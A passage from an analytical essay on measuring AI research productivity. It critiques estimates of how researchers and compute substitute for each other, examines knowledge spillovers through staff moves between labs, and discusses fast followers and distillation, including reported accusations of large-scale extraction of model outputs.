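The frontier-experiment regression therefore has training compute on both sides. Write a for the constant (including any developer effects), b for the coefficient on relative wages, c for the coefficient on training compute and e for the error:

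ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H = a + b ln(w/r) + c ln K_tra + e

Moving headcount to the left gives:

ln H = −(a + ln 3) − b ln(w/r) + (1 − c) ln K_tra − e

This is equivalent to regressing headcount on relative wages at a given level of training compute, for which least squares gives the same b with its sign reversed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, at the same training compute, headcount was 0.10% higher when relative wages were 1% higher. Replacing one third with one tenth, or with ten, would change only the constant. The regression appears to explain 98% of the variation, but this is partly because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

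Fixing the ratio also means that every lab runs the same number of frontier experiments, x/3, every year. If researchers and experiments were perfect complements, a cost-minimising lab that ran a constant number of experiments would keep its staff constant too. Yet in the same dataset, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

This contradiction doesn't show up in the regression because the theory's restriction wasn't imposed. The coefficient on training compute should equal 1 − σ, but Whitfill and Wu let it take any value and report only the coefficient on relative wages. Under the restriction, if the number of experiments is constant, headcount should rise in proportion to the relative price of a frontier experiment raised to the power σ. If that price tripled each year while headcount doubled, σ would be ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63. Researchers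 and frontier experiments would still be complements, but far from perfect ones.

The compute model doesn't use research compute either. Its estimate of 2.58 is the slope from a regression of training compute per employee on relative wages, so it applies to research only if research compute and training compute always grew at the same rate.

### Whether one third is right

The one-third figure comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the $1 billion was an accounting charge for spending spread over "multiple years". It assumes two years, which would make the amount spent on research compute in 2024 $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

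Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio of one third to a narrower quantity than OpenAI's training budget. Their training compute figures come from a database of released models, so they cover mainly final training runs. Later estimates by Denain and Wu imply that the rest of R&D compute cost 3.4 times as much as final runs at MiniMax, about 7 times as much at Z.ai and about 9 times as much at OpenAI. Measured by cost, one third is therefore too low by a factor of 10 to 28. The gap is probably smaller when measured in computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

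A forum reader noticed the same problem by comparing costs. The method estimates that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations of research compute, which would cost around $30 million, but the company was spending at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that if true research compute is q times the recorded amount, the estimate of σ is still correct as long as q is unrelated to relative prices.

That is true of a constant error, but relative wages rose throughout the decade, so any steady trend in q would be correlated with them. If q had grown by 20% a year while relative wages rose 1.7-fold, the compute model would have underestimated σ by about 0.3. The ratio can also change abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that, just after the panel ends, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than it had for GPT-4.5's, in a year when its R&D compute spending grew. Whitfill and Wu warn that a large change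 in the ratio could make both results wrong, and the frontier-experiment result badly wrong.

### Ten years of shared trends

The regressions include developer effects but no period effects. Compute became cheaper for all four labs at once, and all of them scaled up, so each estimate mostly comes from comparing two trends over time. Using only DeepMind's data gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01, close to the results for all four labs, which suggests that comparing developers added little. If labs bought more compute because they had discovered that larger models work better, the regression would count those purchases as a response to prices.

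Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that prices and purchases can influence each other or share a hidden cause. They therefore used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect a lab's compute per employee only by changing relative prices. The results barely changed. But if local wages also rose steadily, they would predict the relative price just by sharing its trend. In the frontier-experiment model, the instrument is also slightly weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9 against a conventional minimum of 10.

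Where pay is calculated from company accounts, as total staff spending divided by headcount, errors in headcount also pull the estimate of σ towards 1 in both models. For example, overestimating headcount lowers both recorded pay and recorded compute per employee. Where pay is estimated from salaries, Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total compensation. Shares in AI companies have become far more valuable since 2017, so recorded pay has probably grown more slowly than actual pay.

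Whitfill and Wu suggest choosing between their models by adding training compute to the regression. If the compute model were right, this shouldn't change the coefficient on relative wages, but it does. The test can't settle the question with their data, because recorded research compute is training compute divided by three. Any error in the compute estimates, or any purchase that prices didn't cause, could change the coefficient.

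A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the paper for only one of its two results, the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labour.

### Using spending shares as elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues propose a simpler way to weight staff and compute, using each input's share of research spending. If a lab minimises its costs, that share equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to the input.

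The argument again relies on the last dollar being equally useful whether it is spent on compute or staff. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on researchers. One percent more compute costs $600,000, and one percent more staff costs $400,000. If every extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort, the gains are in the ratio 6 to 4. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort so that 1% more of every input produces 1% more research effort. The elasticities must therefore add up to 1, which makes them 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for staff.

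The method needs only one year of accounts and works for any σ. But the shares depend heavily on what an analyst counts. According to Whitfill, the best available figures for OpenAI in 2024 were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. If salaries were 40% of total pay, staff cost $1.75 billion. If research compute includes everything except final training runs, it cost about $4.5 billion. These choices give the following shares for staff:

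| | $1bn of research compute | $4.5bn of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries only ($0.7bn) | 41% | 13% |
| Estimated total pay ($1.75bn) | 64% | 28% |

Pay in shares has since become too large to ignore. OpenAI's share-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how fast total research effort is growing by weighting the growth of staff and experimental compute by each input's share of spending. They then divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get the return to research. They lacked data on the shares, but the weights make no difference in their calibration because both inputs grow threefold a year. The weights do matter at a lab where the inputs grow at different rates.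 For example, if staff doubles, compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency triples, then with a staff share of 13%, research effort grows 4.4-fold and the return is 0.74. With a staff share of 64%, effort grows 2.8-fold and the return is 1.07.

### When spending shares mislead

The method underestimates compute's importance when a lab can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price. Suppose compute has an elasticity of 0.8 and staff 0.2, and the lab spends $20 million on staff. It wants to spend $80 million on compute, but its supplier can deliver only $40 million worth. Compute's share of spending is then 67% rather than 80%.

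Long contracts like Anthropic's can cause the opposite error. If a lab has promised to pay for more chips than its researchers can use well, its spending exaggerates what another chip would add.

Strategic hiring inflates the share attributed to staff. A company may pay a famous researcher partly to keep that person away from a rival, or to impress investors. That part of the salary buys no research, but the method would still count it as evidence of the researcher's contribution.

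When an AI company grows quickly, its spending on chips and staff doesn't match what they currently contribute. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its main cloud provider at the time. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company growing this fast pays for chips it has only begun to use and for recruits who are still learning the job. Hiring also takes up the time of experienced staff, who have to train the recruits. If the lab hires less for that reason, payroll's share of spending understates what another fully trained researcher would add.

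These distortions could be large. One forum reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. The elasticities would then be 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for chips, so a cost-minimising lab should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader estimated the actual spending ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that. Whitfill replied that the OpenAI figures give a ratio of 0.7, which reduces the discrepancy to a factor of 3.5. But Whitfill accepted that the cost of growing quickly and discounts for bulk purchases could violate the model's assumptions and bias the estimate of σ.

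Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending remains informative when labs don't minimise costs perfectly, because it reflects what they believe each input is worth. This argument applies when a lab has misjudged the value of an input, but not when it knew the right mix and couldn't buy it.

Even a correct share applies only to the lab's current mix of labour and compute. If each has a share of 50% and σ is 0.5, multiplying labour by ten while compute stays fixed lowers labour's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.09. If σ is 2, the same change raises the elasticity to 0.76. An analyst therefore also needs σ to predict the effect of a large increase in labour.

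To measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ), Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 when σ is 2. Few managers could judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The gap would be wider with ten times the researchers, which would multiply progress by 1.8 or 4.3 respectively, but managers would be guessing because none of them has run a lab with that mix of researchers and compute.

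## Knowledge and staff that move between developers

The panel regression explains a lab's progress by its own inputs and by gains common to every lab. It has no term for the effect of one lab's chips and researchers on another lab's models. Statisticians call such effects interference, which *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) defines as a situation in which a unit's outcome depends on other units' treatments as well as its own.

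Interference is different from a common shock, which is an outside event that affects several labs at once. When Nvidia starts selling a better chip, every customer's models may improve, but no lab has changed another's results. The distinction matters for predictions because if lab A cut its research budget, its rivals could still buy the new chip but would have less to learn from A.

### Spillovers between the three labs

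Suppose labs B and C in the original three-lab example each gain 2 extra points from what A learned. The table shows how this and other spillovers change the estimates. In every row, the true effect of doubling a lab's own compute is still 4 points, and that of doubling its own staff is still 1 point.

| What spills over | Gains of A, B and C | Estimate for compute | Estimate for staff | Common gain |
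|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 6, 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C learn 2 points' worth from A | 10, 8, 9 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Every lab gains 2 points | 12, 8, 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A learns 2 points' worth from the others | 12, 6, 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Only C learns 2 points' worth from A | 10, 6, 9 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

When B and C learn from A, A finishes 2 points ahead of B, so A's extra doubling of compute appears to be worth 2 points instead of 4. The regression then attributes 3 of B's 8 points to B's own inputs and the other 5 to common progress.

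A spillover that reaches every lab equally doesn't bias either coefficient, because the period effect absorbs it. The period effect would also absorb a better chip, so the regression can't separate the two. Uneven spillovers do bias the coefficients, in a direction that depends on which labs learn. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows that comparing treated and untreated units underestimates an effect when a spillover moves the untreated units in the same direction as the treatment. Labs B and C are the untreated units here, so the estimate for compute is too low if they learn from A and too high if A learns from them.

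All five sets of gains fit the formula perfectly, so a good fit doesn't rule out bias. *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* (2021) derives the bias for a comparison over two periods and shows that its size can't be determined from the data.

There is also more than one correct estimate of what compute contributes, depending on which labs' progress is counted. If B and C learned from experiments that A ran on its extra chips, A's second doubling of compute added 4 points at A and a total of 8 across the three labs. The regression gives 2, but a company deciding whether to buy chips needs the 4-point figure, and someone forecasting progress in the whole field needs the 8-point figure.

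Standard panel methods offer little help with spillovers between developers. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) points out that the usual notation for these methods assumes there are no spillovers, and that little recent work on the methods deals with the problem. If spillovers stay within a group, an analyst can treat the group as a single unit. But AI developers learn from each other across companies and countries, so the group would be the entire industry, and the analyst would have only industry totals, in which compute and staff rise together.

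### How ideas travel

Publications can spread an idea to every lab at once, but developers decide what to publish and when. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If DeepMind publishes a method immediately, much of the benefit shows up in the period effect. Under the embargo, DeepMind can benefit alone for six months. In a panel that covers the years before and after the change, DeepMind's researchers could therefore appear to become more productive only because the lab delayed publication.

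Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also let rivals examine its design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying them or by other means. It argues that copying is probably not enough, partly because the leaders can also copy smaller developers. For example, they can use the new form of attention (the mechanism that relates words to each other) and the new method of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek developed.

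Even if every lab reads a paper on the same day, the paper may help labs with larger training runs more, because methods such as the transformer save more compute in larger runs.

Labs also buy training data from the same suppliers. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, owes its fast growth to the biggest AI companies, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies*. If a supplier sells every lab the same data, the effect is a common shock. The effect becomes interference if one lab pays to find out which kind of data works and the supplier then offers that kind to other labs. No good public figures exist on how often this happens.

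Ideas also spread through conversation, which leaves even less of a record. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers as one route, and suggests that proximity probably helps the compute-rich labs of the San Francisco Bay Area more than developers elsewhere. Comparing developers would then overstate what compute contributes, as in the example where A learns from the other labs.

### Who moves between labs

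Job moves are easier to count. Zeki, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The table gives the figures that Nolan reports for four of these companies.

| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
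| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. In the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to its rivals Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%).

DeepMind was probably still gaining specialists in language and multimodal models, even as its mix of skills changed. Zeki also describes a net loss of this expertise, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these models but only 15.6% of joiners did. At two arrivals per departure, however, every 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 arrivals would include about 31.

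Zeki's growth rates are useful in their own right because they exclude managers, interns and non-technical staff. The remaining staff grew by 1.3 doublings a year at Anthropic and 1.0 at OpenAI. Press reports of total headcount imply a gap of 0.8 doublings a year between the two developers, more than twice as large, although the two sources may cover different years.

Staff were already moving towards Anthropic a year earlier. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). About a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google, and nearly half of its hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*.

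A regression on headcount gives the arrival of a leading researcher no more weight than that of a graduate. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at the start-up Character.ai. Two days after Shazeer left, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

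Pay influences where people go. Fortune (2026), reporting on departures from the start-up Thinking Machines to OpenAI, suggests that young labs may struggle to match the cash that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offer. Knowledge therefore tends to move to companies that can also afford the most chips, which is another reason a regression would overstate the effect of compute.

### What a new hire brings

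A researcher at a large lab learns things from experiments that a smaller employer could not have afforded, including which promising ideas failed at scale. When that researcher changes jobs, the new employer benefits from compute that the lab paid for, even if the researcher takes no documents.

Suppose lab C recruited its new staff from lab A, and they brought knowledge worth 2 points. The estimated value of doubling staff then rises from 1 point to 3, as in the last row of the table of spillovers. C gained 3 points from its recruits, so the estimate is right for a lab that can hire from a better-informed rival. But it's too high for a lab that hires graduates, and for the whole industry, because labs can't all get ahead by recruiting from each other. It would also exaggerate what a lab gains from AI systems that do researchers' work, since those systems don't come with a rival's experimental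 results.

Departures can have the opposite effect on the estimate. A lab that loses a researcher keeps that researcher's code and results. If its models continue to improve for a while, staff will look less important than they are.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures a firm's place in the network of job moves with PageRank, which gives a firm a high score if it attracts workers from other high-scoring firms. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the next year, even after accounting for AI staff, other staff, assets, cash, and firm and year effects. The result fits the idea that hires carry knowledge, but people may also prefer to join companies whose prospects are improving. The data end in 2022, when the top tenth of firms received 73% of all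 AI hires from other firms, up from 56% in 2010.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, measured more directly what firms gain from their hires' former employers. For each of 3,502 public US companies between 2010 and 2023, they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = Σⱼ (share of the firm's AI hires that came from firm j) × (AI workers as a share of firm j's workforce)

Wang and colleagues calculated the average share of staff working on AI at the firms from which each company recruited its AI workers, weighted by the number of hires. If half of a company's AI hires came from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI, and half from one where 2% do, the average is 6%. They added the logarithm of this average to a regression of sales on materials, capital, AI staff and other staff. The coefficient was about 0.005, so a company with twice the average had about 0.35% higher sales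 from the same inputs. They consider this large because AI workers were only 0.2% of employees. For comparison, they cite Tambe and Hitt's estimate that hiring experienced IT workers from IT-intensive firms brings gains worth 20–30% of those firms' own returns on IT.

The AI estimate is a weak guide to frontier labs because few of the companies studied train large models. Wang and colleagues include industry effects but no firm effects, because each company's hiring sources change too little over time. A well-run company that always recruits from good sources could therefore raise the coefficient without learning anything from its hires.

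To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete agreements, which prevent people from joining a rival for a period after leaving. The estimated spillover remained positive, but it grew so much that they interpret only its sign. There is little such variation among the leading AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, which bans these agreements, while DeepMind holds some researchers to them for six to 12 months, according to Fortune.

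### Adding rivals' research to the regression

Economists who study innovation often include other firms' research as a further input. In the 1980s Adam Jaffe proposed weighting each firm's R&D by how close its technology is to that of the firm under study:

Pᵢₜ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Rⱼₜ, for all firms j other than i

P is the pool of outside research available to firm i, R is firm j's accumulated R&D, and w is the closeness of the two firms, from 0 to 1. Jaffe measured closeness by comparing the fields in which firms held patents. If sᵢ lists the shares of firm i's patents in each field, then:

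wᵢⱼ = (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (|sᵢ| × |sⱼ|)

Two labs that each devote 80% of their work to language and 20% to robotics have a closeness of 1. If one of them reverses those shares, closeness falls to 0.47. The pool then enters the regression with its own coefficient, so the coefficients on a lab's own compute and staff no longer include the effect of the spillover.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses two pools of other firms' R&D because a rival's research can both teach a firm something and take away its customers. One pool weights firms by how close their technology is, and the other by how much their product markets overlap. Among US firms, the knowledge effect was clearly larger than the loss of customers to rivals, and the gross return to society from R&D was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. Lab A's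 second doubling of compute also has a two-to-one ratio, with 8 points for the three labs together and 4 for A alone. Smaller firms created less benefit for others because they worked more in technological niches.

Common shocks could produce a similar pattern. If a new opportunity leads every firm in a field to spend more on research, the pool and the firms' results rise together even if no firm learns from another. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affected firms' R&D spending for reasons unrelated to such opportunities.

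To build these pools for AI labs, an analyst would need each lab's research compute and research staff for every year, plus a measure of closeness between labs. Patents and papers would miss much of what labs keep secret. Job postings could help, but Epoch AI's archive covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could provide a closeness weight for only one pair of labs. A pool based on hires would require the number of researchers who moved between each pair of labs each year. Zeki's data could supply much of this, but online profiles have gaps. SignalFire (2026) had to leave Meta out of its analysis of frontier labs because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta AI separately from the rest of the company.

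The closest equivalent to a tax change would be an outside event that altered one lab's research, such as a late chip delivery or a power failure at a data centre. The analyst would need to know when it happened and how much research compute the lab lost, information that companies seldom publish.

The weights also have to differ between labs. If all labs are equally close, each lab's pool is the industry's total research minus its own. The total is the same for every lab in a given year, so the pools differ only because the labs' own research differs, which the regression already includes. The leading labs all work mainly on large language models, so their weights may be nearly equal.

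With only three labs, adding a spillover term for B and C leaves three equations and four unknowns. A fourth lab could provide the missing equation if it had grown exactly as B did but learned nothing from A. If that lab gained 6 points, the estimated value of doubling compute would again be 4.

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) describes studies in other fields that looked for a comparison group unaffected by spillovers. Such a group is hard to find among AI developers, because any developer with competitive models has almost certainly learned from the others. Other studies treat their estimate as a lower bound, but that requires knowing the direction of the spillovers.

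### The reflection problem

Choosing the weights requires knowing who learns from whom, and data on labs' results can't supply this. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named the difficulty the reflection problem. In a simple version of Manski's model, each lab's capability depends partly on the average capability of the labs in its group:

y = βȳ + γz + u

Here y is a lab's capability, ȳ is the group average, z is the lab's own inputs, and u is everything else, which averages zero. The spillover is β, and γ is the direct effect of the inputs. Averaging both sides over the group gives ȳ = βȳ + γz̄, so ȳ = γz̄ / (1 − β). The group's average capability is therefore just its average inputs multiplied by a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

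expected y = γz + (β / (1 − β)) γz̄

If all the labs in a group have the same inputs, z equals z̄ and the right-hand side becomes γz / (1 − β). If capability then rises by 8 points with each doubling of inputs, the direct effect γ could be 8 with no spillover, or 4 with a β of 0.5. More data from labs with equal inputs would not show which is correct.

An analyst also can't measure the spillover if average inputs are the same in every group, because it then can't be distinguished from a constant. Manski concludes that estimation can work only when the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to the inputs. An analyst who doesn't already know the groups can't determine whether spillovers exist.

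In a panel of AI developers, the obvious group is all the labs active in a given year, but that group has only one average per year, which the period effect absorbs. Jaffe's pools avoid the circular part of the problem by using rivals' research instead of their results, though they still require knowing in advance who learns from whom.

Spillovers would be easier to trace if some developers didn't recruit from each other. If C recruited only from B, and B only from A, an unexpected change in A's compute could affect C only through B. The analyst could then see how much of B's improvement passed to C. This would require dated records of job moves, recruiting patterns that stayed this limited over time, and confidence that ideas didn't spread in other ways. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all recruited from DeepMind within the same year, and they can all read published papers.

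Manski also mentions controlled experiments and people's own accounts of their behaviour as sources of evidence. Labs could ask their researchers where each important method in a new model came from and how long the lab would have taken to develop it independently. The answers would give direct estimates of who learns from whom, although researchers may not remember, or may not want to admit, that an idea came from a former employer.

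## Fast followers and training on rivals' outputs

A developer can learn from a rival's model without hiring the people who made it. A fast follower reproduces a rival's advance soon after it appears and at lower cost. Sometimes it knows little more than that the advance is possible. In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so rivals train on the text the models produce.

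Two labs may also release similar models months apart because each reached the same idea independently. This causes no bias, since each lab used its own chips and researchers. But a fast follower avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments, and a student model benefits from the compute that trained its teacher. The panel regression includes neither those experiments nor that compute in the later lab's inputs.

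Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, gives an example of following without distillation. A small academic team that knew only the broad design of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 built RoseTTAFold within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it took about half as much compute to train.

### How imitation hides the effect of compute

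Suppose a leader has eight times as much compute as a follower, which is three doublings, and each doubling is worth 4 points. Without distillation, the follower would be 12 points behind. If distillation closes three-quarters of that gap, the follower is 3 points behind. An analyst comparing the two labs would conclude that a doubling of compute is worth 1 point instead of 4. If the analyst already knew the true value, they would instead conclude that the follower used its compute 4.8 times as efficiently as the leader.

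Developer effects don't solve this, because the follower's advantage depends on the leader's compute. Let c be the base-2 logarithm of each lab's compute, b the value of a doubling, p common progress, and θ the share of the gap that imitation closes. For the leader L and the follower F:

Y_L = b c_L + p

Y_F = b c_F + p + θb(c_L − c_F)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

Y_L − Y_F = (1 − θ)b(c_L − c_F)

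The estimated value of a doubling of compute is therefore (1 − θ)b, whether the analyst compares the labs' levels or their growth. If the compute gap never changes, the developer effect absorbs the follower's advantage, but both labs' compute then grows at the same rate, so comparing the labs provides no information about compute's effect.

The 1-point estimate is correct for the follower, because it has less to copy when it has more compute of its own. But if the leader doubles its compute, the leader gains 4 points and the follower gains 3 by copying, without adding any compute of its own.

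### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its benchmark scores 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models*. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its figure for o1 is ten times as high, about 4 × 10²⁵, but this is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later training. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that using ten times the compute gained OpenAI only a few months' lead.

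Some of the difference is ordinary progress. If methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, 4.3 months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. That leaves a factor of about 4 to 7, which could come from DeepSeek's engineering, knowing that reasoning models worked, training on OpenAI's outputs, or an error in the guess for o1's compute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, but the compute figures can't show how much any such data helped.

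Release dates are also a poor guide to how long copying takes. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although it released its own reasoning model months later. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so followers may have been further behind than the release dates suggest.

### What a student learns from its teacher

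DeepSeek also trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table shows these models' scores on AIME (competition maths), MATH (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
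| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training data contained about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training the 14B model on them once takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba had already used 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the original model, so distillation raised the model's recorded compute by about 0.02%. That total doesn't include the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train R1.

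How efficient a student looks depends on the test. Ho finds that the distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than other models to match their GPQA scores, but orders of magnitude less to match their MATH scores. The 1.5B student scores only 10 points lower than the 32B student on MATH, but 28 points lower on GPQA and 44 lower on AIME. An analyst using MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability the smallest student had kept.

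### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

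Anthropic wrote that these labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It gave no comparison of their models trained with and without Claude's outputs. It also had an interest in the conclusion, which it used to argue for export controls on chips.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, is more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, for which Olmo 3 used a dataset of 20 billion tokens, but Lambert doubts that it was crucial. He expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect. But on the same assumption, DeepSeek collected roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, close to the amount it used to distil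 R1 into Qwen. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't show how much distillation helped, and Lambert notes that some teacher models' outputs even make student models worse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave volumes for five. The volumes cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
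|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These are counts of requests, and not every request produced training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic's count for Alibaba had risen steeply since June, when Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

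American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate imitation from a lab's own work. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two months later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry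 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Moonshot could have both distilled rivals' models and made its own innovations, and a regression would need a measure of how much each contributed.

### Teachers in the "secret sauce" data

Mertens and colleagues include teacher models among the sources of a developer's advantage. One of the most efficient models in their study, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro with only 10²¹·⁴ training operations. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the formula implies about 100 billion training tokens, whereas the compute for Qwen2.5-14B implies about 19 trillion. Minitron probably inherited much of its ability from a larger teacher model, whose training Mertens and colleagues don't count.

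Training on text from stronger models could also explain why Microsoft appears about 60 times as efficient as small developers. This kind of training should help small models most, because very large models have few stronger ones to learn from. Microsoft's results fit this pattern, since it ranks near the top in the full sample but about average among the named developers' larger models. However, the study doesn't report how Microsoft trained its models, and the study's estimates for large models are unstable. Testing the explanation would require knowing which models produced the training text for each Microsoft model.

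### Can imitation make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese models trail the leaders by only months. On one view, imitation must make up for the difference in compute. Chinese labs probably aren't inventing better methods faster, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Companies with plenty of compute also invented the transformer and reasoning models. Imitation, however, should help followers most, because they have stronger models to learn from.

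Ho accepts much of this but doubts that imitation is worth a factor of ten, partly because leaders copy followers too. Imitation also takes time. Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day might need three months to train its own version, while the leader moved further ahead. Ho also cites a study of other industries, where a 10% rise in R&D at technologically similar firms increased a firm's market value by only 2–3%.

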